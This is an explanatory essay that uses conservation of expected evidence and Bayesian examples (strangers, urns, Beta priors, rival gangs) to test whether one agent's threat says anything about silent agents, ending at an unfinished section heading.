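# What One Agent's Threat Tells You About Other Agents: Conservation of Expected Evidence and Conditional Threats

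## What a threat is and how it counts as evidence

A conditional threat is a statement of the form "I will do X unless you do Y", where X is bad for the hearer. The hearer learns something about the agent who made the threat, where an agent is a person, a state or anything else that can choose. According to one argument, the hearer also learns something about agents who made no threat. Evidence must balance, the argument goes, so the agents who kept quiet must be more likely to do X to someone who complies, and the threat therefore gives no reason to comply. The argument relies on a theorem of probability, but whether the theorem supports the conclusion depends partly on what a threat is evidence of.

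### Three claims in one sentence

The political scientist Slantchev, in the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, defines a threat as a pledge to make an opponent worse off for acting against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward an opponent for acting in line with them. In the threat "do Y or I will do X", doing Y is compliance and not doing it is refusal. Such a threat combines three claims: that the speaker can do X, will do X after refusal, and will not do X after compliance. Good evidence for one of these claims may be poor evidence for another.

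*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, uses a story to distinguish ability from intention. A fictional chemist who supplies explosives to anarchists walks safely past the London police with nitroglycerin in his jacket and his hand on the ball that would set it off. The authorities know what he makes, but a young companion wonders why they would believe that he would actually blow himself up.

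Deterrence is about intentions, as Schelling remarks in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026), although military planners traditionally look only at what an enemy can do. He had heard Frenchmen doubt whether the United States would launch its missiles if someone attacked France, which is a doubt about American will. A speaker may fail to carry out a threat because it was a bluff from the start, or because the speaker meant it sincerely and then had second thoughts. Slantchev gives a reason for second thoughts, which is that when a threat fails to influence the other side, its maker faces a loss they had hoped to avoid.

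Speakers often leave the claim about restraint after compliance unspoken, so it is easy to overlook. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, that the pain has to appear contingent on the victim's behaviour, so a threat works only with a matching assurance. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro complain in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that scholars of international relations have mostly studied the threat and neglected the assurance. Pauly (2025), in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes an "assurance dilemma": the steps a coercer takes to make a threat more severe and more believable also make it harder to believe that compliance will bring safety, and a hearer who expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in.

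So what matters to the hearer is how the agent's conduct depends on the hearer's choice, and three types of agent cover the cases of interest. An enforcer will do X if you refuse and will not if you comply. A reverser will do X if you comply and will not if you refuse; think of a rival gang that attacks shopkeepers who pay protection money to the first gang. A neutral agent will not do X whatever you do, and if it threatens, it is bluffing. (There is a fourth possibility, an agent who does X regardless. Such an agent may be very bad news, but your choice makes no difference to what it does, so it can stay out of the calculation.)

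### Bayes' rule and the balance of evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation. Take a hypothesis H, say "this stranger is an enforcer", and an observation E, say "this stranger threatens me". Start from the odds on H, which are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. Multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable E is if H is true, divided by how probable E is if H is false:

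odds on H after E = odds on H before E × P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

P(E|H) is the probability of E given H. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of H, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. How alarming the threat sounds matters only to the extent that enforcers sound alarming more often than other people.

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem about the two ways the observation can turn out. The probability you hold now equals the average of the probabilities you could hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is:

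P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

The proof takes two lines.

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

= P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

The first line holds because E either happens or does not. The second line holds because the probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given that one.

An average lies between the things it averages. So if E would raise the probability of H, the absence of E must lower it (provided that both results are possible). Moving the terms around also shows by how much:

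[P(H|E) − P(H)] × P(E) = [P(H) − P(H|not E)] × P(not E)

If an observation would raise your estimate, the size of that rise times the probability of making the observation equals the size of the fall from not making it times the probability of not making it. So if a rare observation would raise your estimate a lot, not making it lowers your estimate a little.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with less lopsided numbers. An analyst watches a series of trials. On one hypothesis, each trial succeeds with probability one half. On the other, the chance of success could be anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally plausible. She starts at 50–50 and then sees five successes in a row, which raises her probability for the second hypothesis to 16/19, or about 84%. A success on the sixth trial has a probability of about 80%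 and a likelihood ratio of 12/7, and would raise the second hypothesis to about 90%. A failure has a probability of about 20% and a likelihood ratio of 2/7, and would lower it to about 60%. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 16/19. She expects to learn something from the sixth trial, but she has no grounds for shifting her belief before it happens, and the same is true for any number of future trials.

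### One stranger

Suppose that, of 1,000 strangers, 2 are enforcers, 2 are reversers and 996 are neutral. Enforcers threaten half the time, neutral strangers 0.4% of the time, and reversers never. You meet one of the 1,000 at random. Before the stranger speaks, the chance that you have met an enforcer is 0.2%.

If you met all of them, you would expect one threat from the enforcers (half of 2) and 3.984 from the neutral agents (0.4% of 996), or 4.984 in total. A stranger who threatens you therefore has about a 20% chance (1 in 4.984) of being an enforcer. You would expect the other 995.016 to say nothing, including one enforcer, so the chance that a silent stranger is an enforcer is about 0.1%.

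| Type | Number | Expected threats | Chance of this type after a threat | Chance of this type after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | 2 | 1 | 20.06% | 0.1005% |
| Reverser | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.2010% |
| Neutral | 996 | 3.984 | 79.94% | 99.6985% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. An enforcer threatens with probability 0.5, and a stranger who is not an enforcer threatens with probability 3.984/998, or about 0.4%, so the likelihood ratio is about 125. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 499 by this ratio gives odds of roughly 1 to 4 that a stranger who threatens is an enforcer.

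And the balance holds. A threat has a probability of 0.4984% and silence has a probability of 99.5016%, so the weighted average is

0.2006 × 0.004984 + 0.001005 × 0.995016 ≈ 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002

which is the 0.2% you started with. The threat moves your estimate up by nearly 20 percentage points, and silence moves it down by a tenth of a point. That looks unfair until you notice that silence is about 200 times as common.

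In the example, even with a likelihood ratio of 125, the stranger who threatens you is four times as likely to be bluffing as to be an enforcer, because enforcers were so rare to begin with. The result is also very sensitive to how often neutral agents bluff. If they did so 4% of the time, ten times as often, a threat would raise the chance of an enforcer to only about 2.4%. The calculation concerns only this stranger, and a conclusion about other agents requires a further step that does not follow from the theorem.

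### Where the principle comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, proposed the name in his 2007 blog post *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, since witches pretend to be good. They treated both fear in prison and the lack of it as proof too. Yudkowsky argues that this reasoning is mathematically wrong as well as unjust, because if a good life makes it more likely that a woman is a witch, an evil life must make it less likely. He makes the same criticism of the wartime claim that an absence of sabotage was evidence of a Japanese-American fifth column. In any single trial, an onlooker hears only one branch of the reasoning, which helps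 explain why people can argue this way without being challenged.

The mathematics behind conservation of expected evidence is much older than the name. It is the law of total probability applied to beliefs. Probability theorists also know it through martingales, the standard model of a fair game. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. Metodiev and colleagues cite earlier works for the idea, including books by Lévy (1937) and Doob (1953) and a dissertation by Ville (1939). They also quote Doob's 1971 remark that "the game man plays with nature as he learns more and more is fair".

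Conservation of expected evidence is closely related to a principle philosophers call reflection. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1984 that, supposing your future self will believe something to degree r, you should believe it to degree r now. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, identifies this with the martingale property and compares it with two weaker principles, that your present belief should lie within the range of beliefs you may come to hold and that it should equal their average. The averaging principle looks just like conservation of expected evidence, but they differ in a way that matters for threats. Conservation of expected evidence is about the probabilities you now assign given E and given its absence. You can use it to predict your future beliefs only if you will actually revise them to match those probabilities.

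People often won't update correctly on evidence. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects counterexamples to reflection that other philosophers had raised. In one, a drug will leave you 99% sure that you can fly by flapping your arms. Knowing that you will take it gives you no reason to believe today that you can fly. In a subtler one, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so eloquent that you will be certain of heads if he reports heads. You should then be only 95% sure (the 90% chance that he knows, plus half of the 10% chance that he is guessing). Briggs concludes that reflection applies only to people who are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence, and that people who are nearly certain of this should come close to obeying it.

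A frightened hearer has the same problem as Persi's audience. Suppose that, in the example above, any threat would scare you into certainty that the speaker is an enforcer. Your expected future belief would then be about 0.6%, three times your current belief. The theorem still holds, because a threat supports a belief of only 20% and the excess comes from your fear.

Kevin Dorst goes further and argues that even a rational person's expected future belief can differ from their present one when the evidence is ambiguous. In his example, a woman has seven seconds to complete a word-search, which has a solution if a fair coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. If she finds a word, she knows the coin landed heads. If she finds nothing, she does not know how much to doubt that there is a solution, because she may have missed an obvious one. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a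 post on the rationality forum LessWrong, disputes his argument. The disagreement is about what to believe when you cannot tell what your evidence supports, and it does not affect the two-line proof.

### How people misapply it

Abram Demski thinks he used a wrong version of the principle for some time, and he wrote *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) partly to repair the damage. The post describes six errors.

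You can sometimes predict the direction in which your beliefs will move. Conservation of expected evidence only requires that the average change, weighted by probability, be zero. The slogan that you can't predict the direction is therefore wrong, though the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* has at some point included something like it, in the advice that anyone who can anticipate moving in a particular direction should move now. Demski's counterexample is a universal law that you already mostly believe. Very probably you will see no exception today and your confidence will rise slightly, but there is a very small chance that you will see one and your confidence will collapse. In the example of the strangers, you can be 99.5% sure that your estimate will fall.

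Three of the errors concern how to treat what people with motives say. Someone under pressure to say a particular thing may conclude that none of their words can count as evidence. Demski suggests, with low confidence, naming the pressure aloud. A listener may ignore every argument from someone who had settled on the conclusion beforehand, which taken strictly would mean ignoring a valid mathematical proof from anyone who had only looked for a proof on one side. Or a listener may treat any claim without a stated reason as false, although people often know things they can't justify on demand. Demski's remedy for the one-sided arguer also works well for threats. The listener estimates how convincing the speaker would look given the incentive to convince, then responds to the difference between that estimate and what they see. In the example, a neutral agent would like to be taken for an enforcer,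 and the likelihood ratio already accounts for this through the 0.4% bluffing rate.

Another error is to put the evidence into too broad a class. Someone might notice that people who trust their own reasoning are often wrong, and so lower their confidence in all their own conclusions by the same amount. This ignores whatever distinguishes one piece of reasoning from another. Demski holds that the principle applies to the details. The 20% figure is therefore right only for a hearer who knows nothing except that a stranger from this population made a threat. If the hearer also sees that the stranger is holding a weapon, the observation becomes "a threat from someone with a weapon", which needs its own likelihood ratio.

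The remaining error, which matters most for the argument about silent agents, is the common claim that a "yes" means nothing unless a "no" was possible. Demski corrects this: a "yes" requires only that silence was possible. He finds that when he stops to check whether he is awake, the check is reliable, even though he almost never manages to carry it out while dreaming and so almost never gets the answer "asleep". The observation that he passed the check is balanced by the absence of that observation. Likewise, if E is "this stranger threatened to do X unless I comply", then "not E" is everything else the stranger might have done, nearly all of it silence. The theorem does not require that anyone ever make the opposite threat, to do X if you do comply.

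## Does one agent's threat tell you what other agents will do?

The examples so far have involved one stranger, who either threatens you or doesn't. The argument that a threat gives no reason to comply needs at least two people. A makes the threat, and B is anyone who has made no threat. Parts of the argument appear in online discussions of threats, but a search found no published statement of the whole argument, so the five steps below are a reconstruction.

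### The argument in five steps

1. A says "I will do X unless you do Y". Enforcers say such things more often than other people do, so A is now likelier than before to punish refusal.
2. Evidence must balance. If a threat makes it likelier that someone will punish refusal, the absence of a threat makes it less likely.
3. B and many others made no threat, so they are now less likely to punish refusal.
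4. People who are less likely to punish refusal are, by the same reasoning, likelier to punish compliance.
5. The danger from A if you refuse therefore balances the danger from everyone else if you comply, and A's threat gives you no reason to comply.

The argument is appealing largely because making a threat takes almost no effort. It seems wrong that a stranger could change what you ought to do just by saying something, and the argument offers a tidy explanation of why they can't. Its first step is also sound. In the earlier example, a threat raised the chance that the speaker was an enforcer from 0.2% to about 20%.

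Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend a similar balance for offers. If a stranger promises you a fantastic reward for your wallet, other strangers might, for all you know, reward you just as richly for keeping it. Their argument relies on a disputable judgement about the evidence, that you have no grounds for giving one set of remote possibilities more weight than the other. The five steps are more ambitious because they try to derive the balance from a theorem, without any knowledge of the other people.

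B's own silence might well be evidence about B, and steps 3 and 4 rely on it. To set that aside, suppose that B is asleep on the other side of town and has had no chance to threaten anyone. Is A's threat, by itself, evidence about B?

### The case that did not happen

Yudkowsky's slogan for the rule, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, is that "for every expectation of evidence, there is an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence". It is easy to hear this as a kind of Newton's third law, on which a push in one place produces a push back somewhere else. If A has become more dangerous, someone else must have become less so. With the names filled in, the rule is about something different:

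P(A is an enforcer) = P(A is an enforcer | A threatens) × P(A threatens) + P(A is an enforcer | A keeps quiet) × P(A keeps quiet)

Every term here is about A. The average covers the two possible results of observing A once. In the example, those results would leave you with a probability of either 20% or 0.1%. Once A has made the threat, 0.1% is what you would have believed about A if A had kept quiet. Step 3 applies that number to B, even though it is about A.

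The witch trials show how odd this is. Even if one woman's fear in prison had been evidence of her guilt, it would not have been evidence that the woman in the next cell was innocent.

Part of the confusion may come from averages that are taken over people. If you know that a class averaged 60 on an exam, and the first paper you pick up scored 80, the remaining papers must average less than 60. If 60 was only your guess, the remaining papers could have any average, and you should probably suspect that the exam was easy and raise your guess for them. A probability that you assign to each of a thousand strangers is like the guess, because the actual proportion among them need not match it.

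You can apply the theorem to B, as long as you do it properly:

P(B is an enforcer) = P(B is an enforcer | A threatens) × P(A threatens) + P(B is an enforcer | A keeps quiet) × P(A keeps quiet)

By conservation of expected evidence, if A's threat makes B look safer, then A's silence would have made B look more dangerous, and vice versa. The principle doesn't establish whether the threat makes B look safer or more dangerous, or whether A's behaviour is evidence about B at all.

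The simplest possibility is that it has none. Two events are independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. If B's being an enforcer is independent of A's making a threat, then dividing by the probability of the threat gives

P(B is an enforcer | A threatens) = P(B is an enforcer)

So if B had a 0.2% chance of being an enforcer before A spoke, B still has a 0.2% chance afterwards, and would have had the same chance if A had said nothing. Any weighted average of 0.2% and 0.2% is 0.2%, so conservation of expected evidence holds without any change in B's probability.

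A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post about a stranger who threatens an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars, illustrates independence with a simple game. You win a lottery ticket if you choose 1 and lose if you choose 0. People at other tables are playing too, and some of them are winning tickets, but you should still choose 1. The commenter was arguing against the idea that the existence of many possible gods neutralises Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The same point works against step 5. The fact that many other people might do X gives you no reason to ignore A, unless what they do depends on your answer to A. Even then, A's threat changes the balance among them only if it is evidence about them.

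### Drawing two strangers from a bag

People are often not independent, so A's threat is sometimes evidence about what B will do. But it can raise or lower the probability that B will act in a given way, and you can't work out which from conservation of expected evidence.

A bag holds 1,000 balls, marked like the strangers in the earlier example: 2 enforcers, 2 reversers and 996 neutral agents. You draw one ball for A and then one for B. Before the second draw, you can put A's ball back, keep it out, or put it back along with a new ball of the same type, a scheme that probabilists call Pólya's urn. The table gives the chance that B is an enforcer under each rule.

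| What you do with A's ball | If A is an enforcer | If A is not an enforcer | Average, weighted by A's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put it back | 0.2000% | 0.2000% | 0.2% |
| Keep it out | 0.1001% | 0.2002% | 0.2% |
| Put it back with another like it | 0.2997% | 0.1998% | 0.2% |

Learning that A is an enforcer leaves B's chance of being one unchanged under the first rule, halves it under the second and raises it by half under the third. The last column is the same for all three rules, as the theorem requires. Conservation of expected evidence holds under every rule, so you can't use it to tell which one describes the people around you. For that you need to know something about how they are related.

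A threat falls short of proof that A is an enforcer, so its effect on B is a diluted version of the effect in the table. Write L, for link, for the difference that A's type makes to B:

L = P(B is an enforcer | A is an enforcer) − P(B is an enforcer | A is not an enforcer)

If the threat bears on B only through what it reveals about whether A is an enforcer, then

change in P(B is an enforcer) = L × change in P(A is an enforcer)

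In the example, A's chance rises by nearly 20 percentage points. If you kept A's ball out, L is −1/999, and B's chance falls from 0.2% to about 0.18%. If you put it back with another like it, L is 1/1001, and B's chance rises to about 0.22%. These changes are small, but in the first case the same fall applies to each of the 999 people other than A.

### When you don't know how common enforcers are

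The third rule gives exactly the probabilities you would have if A and B came from the same population and you were unsure what that population was like, even though nobody adds a new enforcer to the world when you meet one. In that ordinary situation, meeting an enforcer is evidence that enforcers are common.

A Beta distribution is the usual way to express uncertainty about a rate. Beta(*a*, *b*) works as though you had already counted *a* enforcers and *b* other people. Your expected rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each new person whose type you learn adds 1 to either *a* or *b*.

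Suppose you arrive in a strange town with a Beta(1, 99) distribution for the rate of enforcers, so that you expect 1%. You then learn for certain that A is one. The distribution becomes Beta(2, 99), and the expected rate is 2/101, or about 1.98%. The chance that B is an enforcer has almost doubled. If you had learned that A was not an enforcer, it would have slipped to 1/101, or about 0.99%. Here is the balance again:

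0.01 × 0.0198 + 0.99 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.0002 + 0.0098 = 0.01

The town would have looked slightly safer if A had turned out to be harmless, and it looks much more dangerous now that A has turned out to be dangerous. So step 3 has the direction backwards in this case. What A did makes B look more dangerous, and dangerous in the same way as A.

The size of the increase depends on how firmly you held your view of the town. Beta(100, 9900) has the same expected rate of 1% but represents a hundred times as much experience, so one certain enforcer raises the rate only to about 1.01%. With Beta(0.1, 9.9), which represents very little experience, one certain enforcer raises it to 10%. A threat that doesn't fully convince you has less effect than a confirmed case. If A's threat raises the chance that A is an enforcer from 1% to 20%, then under the original Beta(1, 99) the chance that B is one rises to about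 1.19%.

If you split the 99 in Beta(1, 99) into 1 reverser and 98 neutral agents, a confirmed enforcer lowers the expected rate of reversers from 1% to 0.99%, because a larger share of the town now seems to be enforcers. This is a small shift away from the conclusion of step 4.

A threat can also raise the expected rate of reversers. Suppose you open your shop during a strike, and a stranger, A, threatens to break the windows unless you close. This may be your first sign that anyone in town cares about the strike, and people who care could be on either side. If your prior for the share of people who care enough to break windows was Beta(2, 98), its mean was 2%. Suppose you also knew that these people were split equally between strikers and strike-breakers. Once you learn that A is a striker who will break your windows if you stay open, the expected share of people who care that much rises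 to 3/101. The expected shares of enforcers and reversers each rise from 1% to about 1.49%.

A's threat makes B more likely to punish compliance, but it makes B exactly as likely to punish refusal, so the change in B's likely behavior doesn't support step 5. B's two possible reactions still balance each other, as do those of everyone else in town, so only A's threat has nothing to offset it.

Hiller and Hasan's dialogue contains a more exotic version of the same link. Their mugger claims magical powers, and their Pascal remarks that two scenarios that bend the laws of nature are not independent, even if they bend them in different ways. That seems right, because if one stranger turned out to have such powers, it would be easier to believe that another had them, including one who wanted to reward people for turning the mugger down. But it would also be easier to believe in others who sided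 with the mugger, and even if those two groups balanced out, Pascal would still have to take the mugger himself into account.

### One passkey among seven billion people

Keeping A's ball out of the bag corresponds to a world with a fixed number of dangerous people. A balance over people exists only in this kind of case.

Suppose that exactly one of the 7 billion people on Earth holds a ten-word passkey that would destroy your company. You have no idea who it is, so each person starts with a 1 in 7 billion chance of being the holder. Then one person, A, claims to hold the passkey and demands 20 dollars. Raising A's chance to 1 in 1,000 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7 million. A bare claim is unlikely to be that strong, but A might also recite a couple of the words.

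The chances must add up to 1, because there is exactly one holder. A's extra chance of almost 1 in 1,000 has to come from the other people. Each of them therefore loses 0.1% of what they had, which is about 1 in 7 trillion. You would never notice the change in any one person, though in total it matches A's gain exactly. (It can also run the other way. You might think that someone who could ruin you would ask for more than 20 dollars, and conclude that A is less likely than average to hold the passkey. Then everyone else becomes very slightly likelier to.)

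So step 3 is correct that A's threat makes B less dangerous to you, but this gives you no reason to think B will hurt you if you comply, and so no reason to refuse. The threat lowers the chance that B has the passkey, and therefore the ability to hurt you, by the same proportion whether or not you pay A. The quota doesn't give B a motive to punish you for paying. If the real holder is a retired teacher in Lisbon who has never heard of A, your payment to A makes no difference to her.

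The balance also depends on assuming that exactly one agent holds the passkey. Suppose instead that, before A's claim, there is a 50% chance that the passkey exists, and that it has just one holder if it does. If the claim raises A's chance to 1 in 1,000, the combined chance of everyone else falls from 50% to 49.95%, and the chance that somebody holds it rises from 50% to 50.05%. The fall in the others' chance now offsets only half of A's rise. And if the passkey might have leaked, evidence that A has it could easily be evidence that B has it too.

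Looser quotas are more common than exact ones. A gang may have one gunman, or may think the police will tolerate one burned shop a year but not two. If one of its debt collectors is ready to carry out a threat this month, the others probably can't be. But the quota covers only that gang, and an outsider has to guess its size.

### Gangs and rivals

Some agents are connected because they talk to each other. If A and B belong to the same gang, A may be speaking for both, and A's threat is then nearly as good evidence about B as a threat from B would be. Suppose B has a 90% chance of being an enforcer if A is one, and a 1% chance if A is not. The link L is then 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. If A's threat raises A's own chance of being an enforcer from 0.2% to 20%, B's chance rises from about 1.2% to 18.8%, roughly a sixteenfold increase, even though B has said nothing.

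Sometimes a threat is about somebody else. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* imagines two muggers approaching you at once. One has a crude homemade pistol, and the other is unarmed but claims to be close friends with a professional sniper, who is probably watching through a telescopic sight. You suggest that the man with the pistol shoot the other and share the money with you. He refuses because he has heard about the sniper, although he has never met her or seen her at work. If you find the unarmed man's claim at all believable, his threat is evidence that the sniper is a danger to anyone who refuses.

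Rivals can produce the pattern that the argument needs. Take a shopkeeper who faces a demand for protection money from gang A, and who fears that gang B will attack shops that pay A. The shopkeeper thought there was a 10% chance that the two gangs were fighting over the street. Gang A threatens shopkeepers 60% of the time on a contested street and 20% of the time on a quiet one. After the threat, the chance that the street is contested is

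(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06/0.24 = 25%

Suppose gang B attacks paying shops half the time on a contested street and never on a quiet one. The chance that paying A will bring an attack from B then rises from 5% to 12.5%. A's threat has made it more likely that someone else will punish compliance, as step 4 requires.

But to reach that conclusion, the shopkeeper had to know that a second gang might exist, that it would want to punish people who pay A, and that A makes more threats when the second gang is around. None of this knowledge comes from the theorem, and the conclusion doesn't depend on B's silence. If gang A instead makes demands mainly on streets from which it has already driven its rivals, the same threat should lower the shopkeeper's estimate of the chance that B will attack.

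The two dangers also don't balance. If there is a 40% chance that gang A will attack a shop that refuses and spare one that pays, then paying prevents 0.4 attacks on average and causes 0.125. Even if gang B were certain to attack paying shops on a contested street, paying would cause only 0.25. The risk that paying provokes gang B is real, and the shopkeeper should count it at its actual size.

### What an exact balance would take

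The net effect of complying is the expected number of agents it stops from doing X minus the expected number it causes to do X. In the case most favorable to the argument, the thousand strangers are all watching and will react to the same choice of yours. Before anyone speaks, you expect 2 enforcers and 2 reversers, so the net effect is zero. Then A makes a threat, which is your only information about the others.

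| How A and the others are related | Expected enforcers | Expected reversers | Net effect of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.199 | 1.998 | 0.201 |
| Fixed numbers of each type | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shared population of unknown make-up | 2.397 | 1.996 | 0.401 |

(The last row treats your past experience of the population as worth 1,000 people, in the same proportions as before.)

If the strangers are independent, the net effect is the 20% chance that A is an enforcer. If they come from a population of unknown make-up, the effect is twice that, because A's threat makes each of the 999 other people very slightly more likely to be an enforcer. The threat leaves the balance unchanged only if the numbers are fixed. In that case you already knew that two people would punish refusal and two would punish compliance, and A's threat only gives you a better idea of who one of them is. The conclusion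 of step 5 is then true, but it was equally true before A made the threat, and steps 3 and 4 are a strange way to reach it.

One could still hope for some subtler relation between people that does the same job. For enforcers, at least, there isn't one, so long as you can't tell the agents apart in advance. Suppose there are n of them, each with the same chance p of being an enforcer (more than 0 and less than 1) and every pair with the same link L. Let K be the number of enforcers among them. The variance of K, which measures how unsure you are of that number, is

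Var(K) = n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)L]

If A's threat raises A's own chance of being an enforcer by d, and tells you about the others only through this, the formula for the change in B's chance applies to each of the other n − 1 agents. The expected number of enforcers therefore changes by

d + (n − 1)Ld = d × [1 + (n − 1)L]

The same bracket appears in both lines. It can't be negative, because a variance can't be, and it is zero only if the variance is zero, which means you already know exactly how many enforcers there are. So a threat that makes A look more dangerous can never reduce the number of enforcers you expect, and it must increase that expected number if you are at all unsure how many there are.

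Only reversers could then make up the difference. They could do so if finding one enforcer were a sign that the other agents included many more reversers than enforcers, by just the right margin. Rival gangs come closest to this, but the shopkeeper's numbers would have to be quite different to produce a tie.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky worries that such ties must be exact. When the stakes are astronomical, any tiny difference between the probabilities on the two sides will settle the decision. He imagines a machine that calculates these probabilities by a fixed procedure, which would have no tendency to make them equal. When only a broken window is at stake, a small imbalance does little harm, so a defender of the five steps could accept a rough balance. But in every row of the table except the one with fixed numbers, the imbalance is as large as the whole danger from A, or twice as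 large.

This doesn't mean you should give in. Doing Y has its own downside, and the people watching may not have been evenly split between enforcers and reversers to begin with. In *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, a commenter called Kindly points out that a minute change in probability decides the matter only if your probabilities were already balanced to within that amount. The same goes for larger changes. If you had good reason to expect five more reversers than enforcers, a threat that raised the expected number of enforcers by a fifth would give you some reason to comply, but not nearly enough. Step 5 makes the stronger claim that the threat gives you no reason at all. For that to follow from a balance over people, you would need to know how many of them will punish refusal and how many will punish compliance, while having little idea who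 they are. People who face threats are rarely in that position, because they are usually unsure how many enemies they have, and a threat is evidence about that number.

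## What an agent's silence tells you about that agent

So far B has been asleep on the other side of town. Suppose instead that B is standing next to A, hears the whole exchange and could join in, but says nothing. B's own behavior is now evidence about B. According to the argument, B's silence makes it less likely that B would punish refusal (step 3) and more likely that B would punish compliance (step 4).

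The first problem with the argument is in step 4. Step 3 is right as long as enforcers make threats more often than other people do. In the running example, silence lowers the chance that a stranger is an enforcer from 0.2% to about 0.1%.

### Where the lost probability goes

Every stranger in the example is an enforcer, a reverser or neutral, so if "enforcer" becomes less probable, the other two types together must become more probable by the same amount. The split between them depends on how common each type is and how often it stays silent.

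| Type | How often this type keeps quiet | Chance before | Chance after silence | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1005% | −0.0995 |
| Reverser | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2010% | +0.0010 |
| Neutral | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6985% | +0.0985 |

About 99% of the lost probability goes to "neutral" and about 1% goes to "reverser". The chance that B will punish you for complying rises from 1 in 500 to roughly 1 in 498. Step 4 is right about the direction of the change, but the change is about a hundredth of the size the argument requires.

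That 1% is more than reversers would get from their numbers alone. Reversers in the example never threaten and neutral people occasionally bluff, so silence fits a reverser slightly better. It raises the probability of "reverser" by 0.5% of its starting value and the probability of "neutral" by only 0.1% of its starting value. But there are 498 neutral people for every reverser, so "neutral" still accounts for nearly all of the increase.

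Step 4 would be correct if nobody were neutral. If we pick one person at random from only the two enforcers and two reversers, and that person stays silent, the probability that they are a reverser rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability that they are an enforcer falls by the same amount. The argument applies this reasoning to everyone, but when neutral people are included, a person who turns out not to be a danger to people who refuse is usually not a danger to anyone.

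A silent stranger has a 0.2010% chance of being a reverser and a 0.1005% chance of being an enforcer, so it is twice as likely to punish compliance as to punish refusal. This makes step 4 look more plausible, but it compares two levels of probability, whereas step 4 is about a change in probability. The gap opened because the chance of "enforcer" halved while the chance of "reverser" barely changed.

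The comparison also depends on the two starting probabilities. If only 1 stranger in 5,000 were a reverser, silence would raise the probability of "reverser" from 0.02% to 0.0201%, the same proportional rise as before. Yet the silent stranger would be five times as likely to be an enforcer as a reverser. Conservation of expected evidence limits how far your probabilities can move on average, but it doesn't determine where they start, which depends on what you already knew about the people around you.

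### Adding up a thousand strangers

The gap between the two levels is tiny for one person, but there may be many silent people, and a thousand of them could matter. With one silent stranger watching, complying prevents 0.001005 attacks on average and causes 0.002010, a net increase of about 0.001.

Take the thousand strangers who are all watching and will all react to the same choice of yours. When A's threat was your only information about them, and their types were independent, the net effect of complying was about +0.2. Keep the independence, but now suppose that every one of them had a chance to threaten you and that you noticed who did. Each person who threatened adds 0.2006 to the net effect, and each person who kept quiet subtracts 0.001005. If *t* of them made threats, then

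net effect of complying = 0.2006 × *t* − 0.001005 × (1,000 − *t*)

| Threats you hear | Expected enforcers | Expected reversers | Net effect of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.005 | 2.010 | −1.005 |
| 1 | 1.205 | 2.008 | −0.803 |
| 2 | 1.404 | 2.006 | −0.602 |
| 5 | 2.003 | 2.000 | +0.003 |
| 10 | 3.001 | 1.990 | +1.011 |

When five of these thousand people have threatened you and 995 have said nothing, the net effect is practically zero. It would be exactly zero at 4.984 threats, the number you would expect from this group. The argument's conclusion therefore holds in this case, and you have no more reason to comply than to refuse.

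Conservation of expected evidence helps explain this. Before anyone spoke, you expected 2 enforcers and 2 reversers, for a net effect of zero. The average of the net effects you might arrive at, weighted by how likely each number of threats is, must therefore also be zero. Each extra threat adds the same amount to the net effect, so the average number of threats gives this average net effect. The zero itself came from assuming as many reversers as enforcers, and the theorem only preserves it on average.

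The expected number of reversers hardly changes across the table, staying at about two. Nearly all the change is in the expected number of enforcers, which rises from one if nobody threatens you to three if ten people do. So even where the conclusion is true, step 4 isn't the reason for it. With five threats, you expect about one enforcer among the people who threatened you, and about one enforcer and two reversers among those who stayed silent.

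If one person threatens you and nobody else speaks, the net effect is −0.8, which is a reason to refuse. You expected about five threats, so hearing only one suggests that there are fewer enforcers than you feared. Your estimate for enforcers falls from 2 to about 1.2, while your estimate for reversers is still about 2.

A's threat counts in favor of complying even when the net effect favors refusing. If A had also kept quiet, the net effect would have been −1.0, so the threat raised it by 0.2, and each further threat raises it by the same amount. The case for refusing comes from the silence of the other 999 people. Taken literally, the claim that A's threat "gives you no reason to comply" is therefore false for any number of threats, though other people's silence can match or outweigh the reason A gave you.

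You would hear exactly five threats, and so get a tie, only about 18% of the time. With four threats the net effect is −0.2, and with six it is +0.2.

### If reversers speak up

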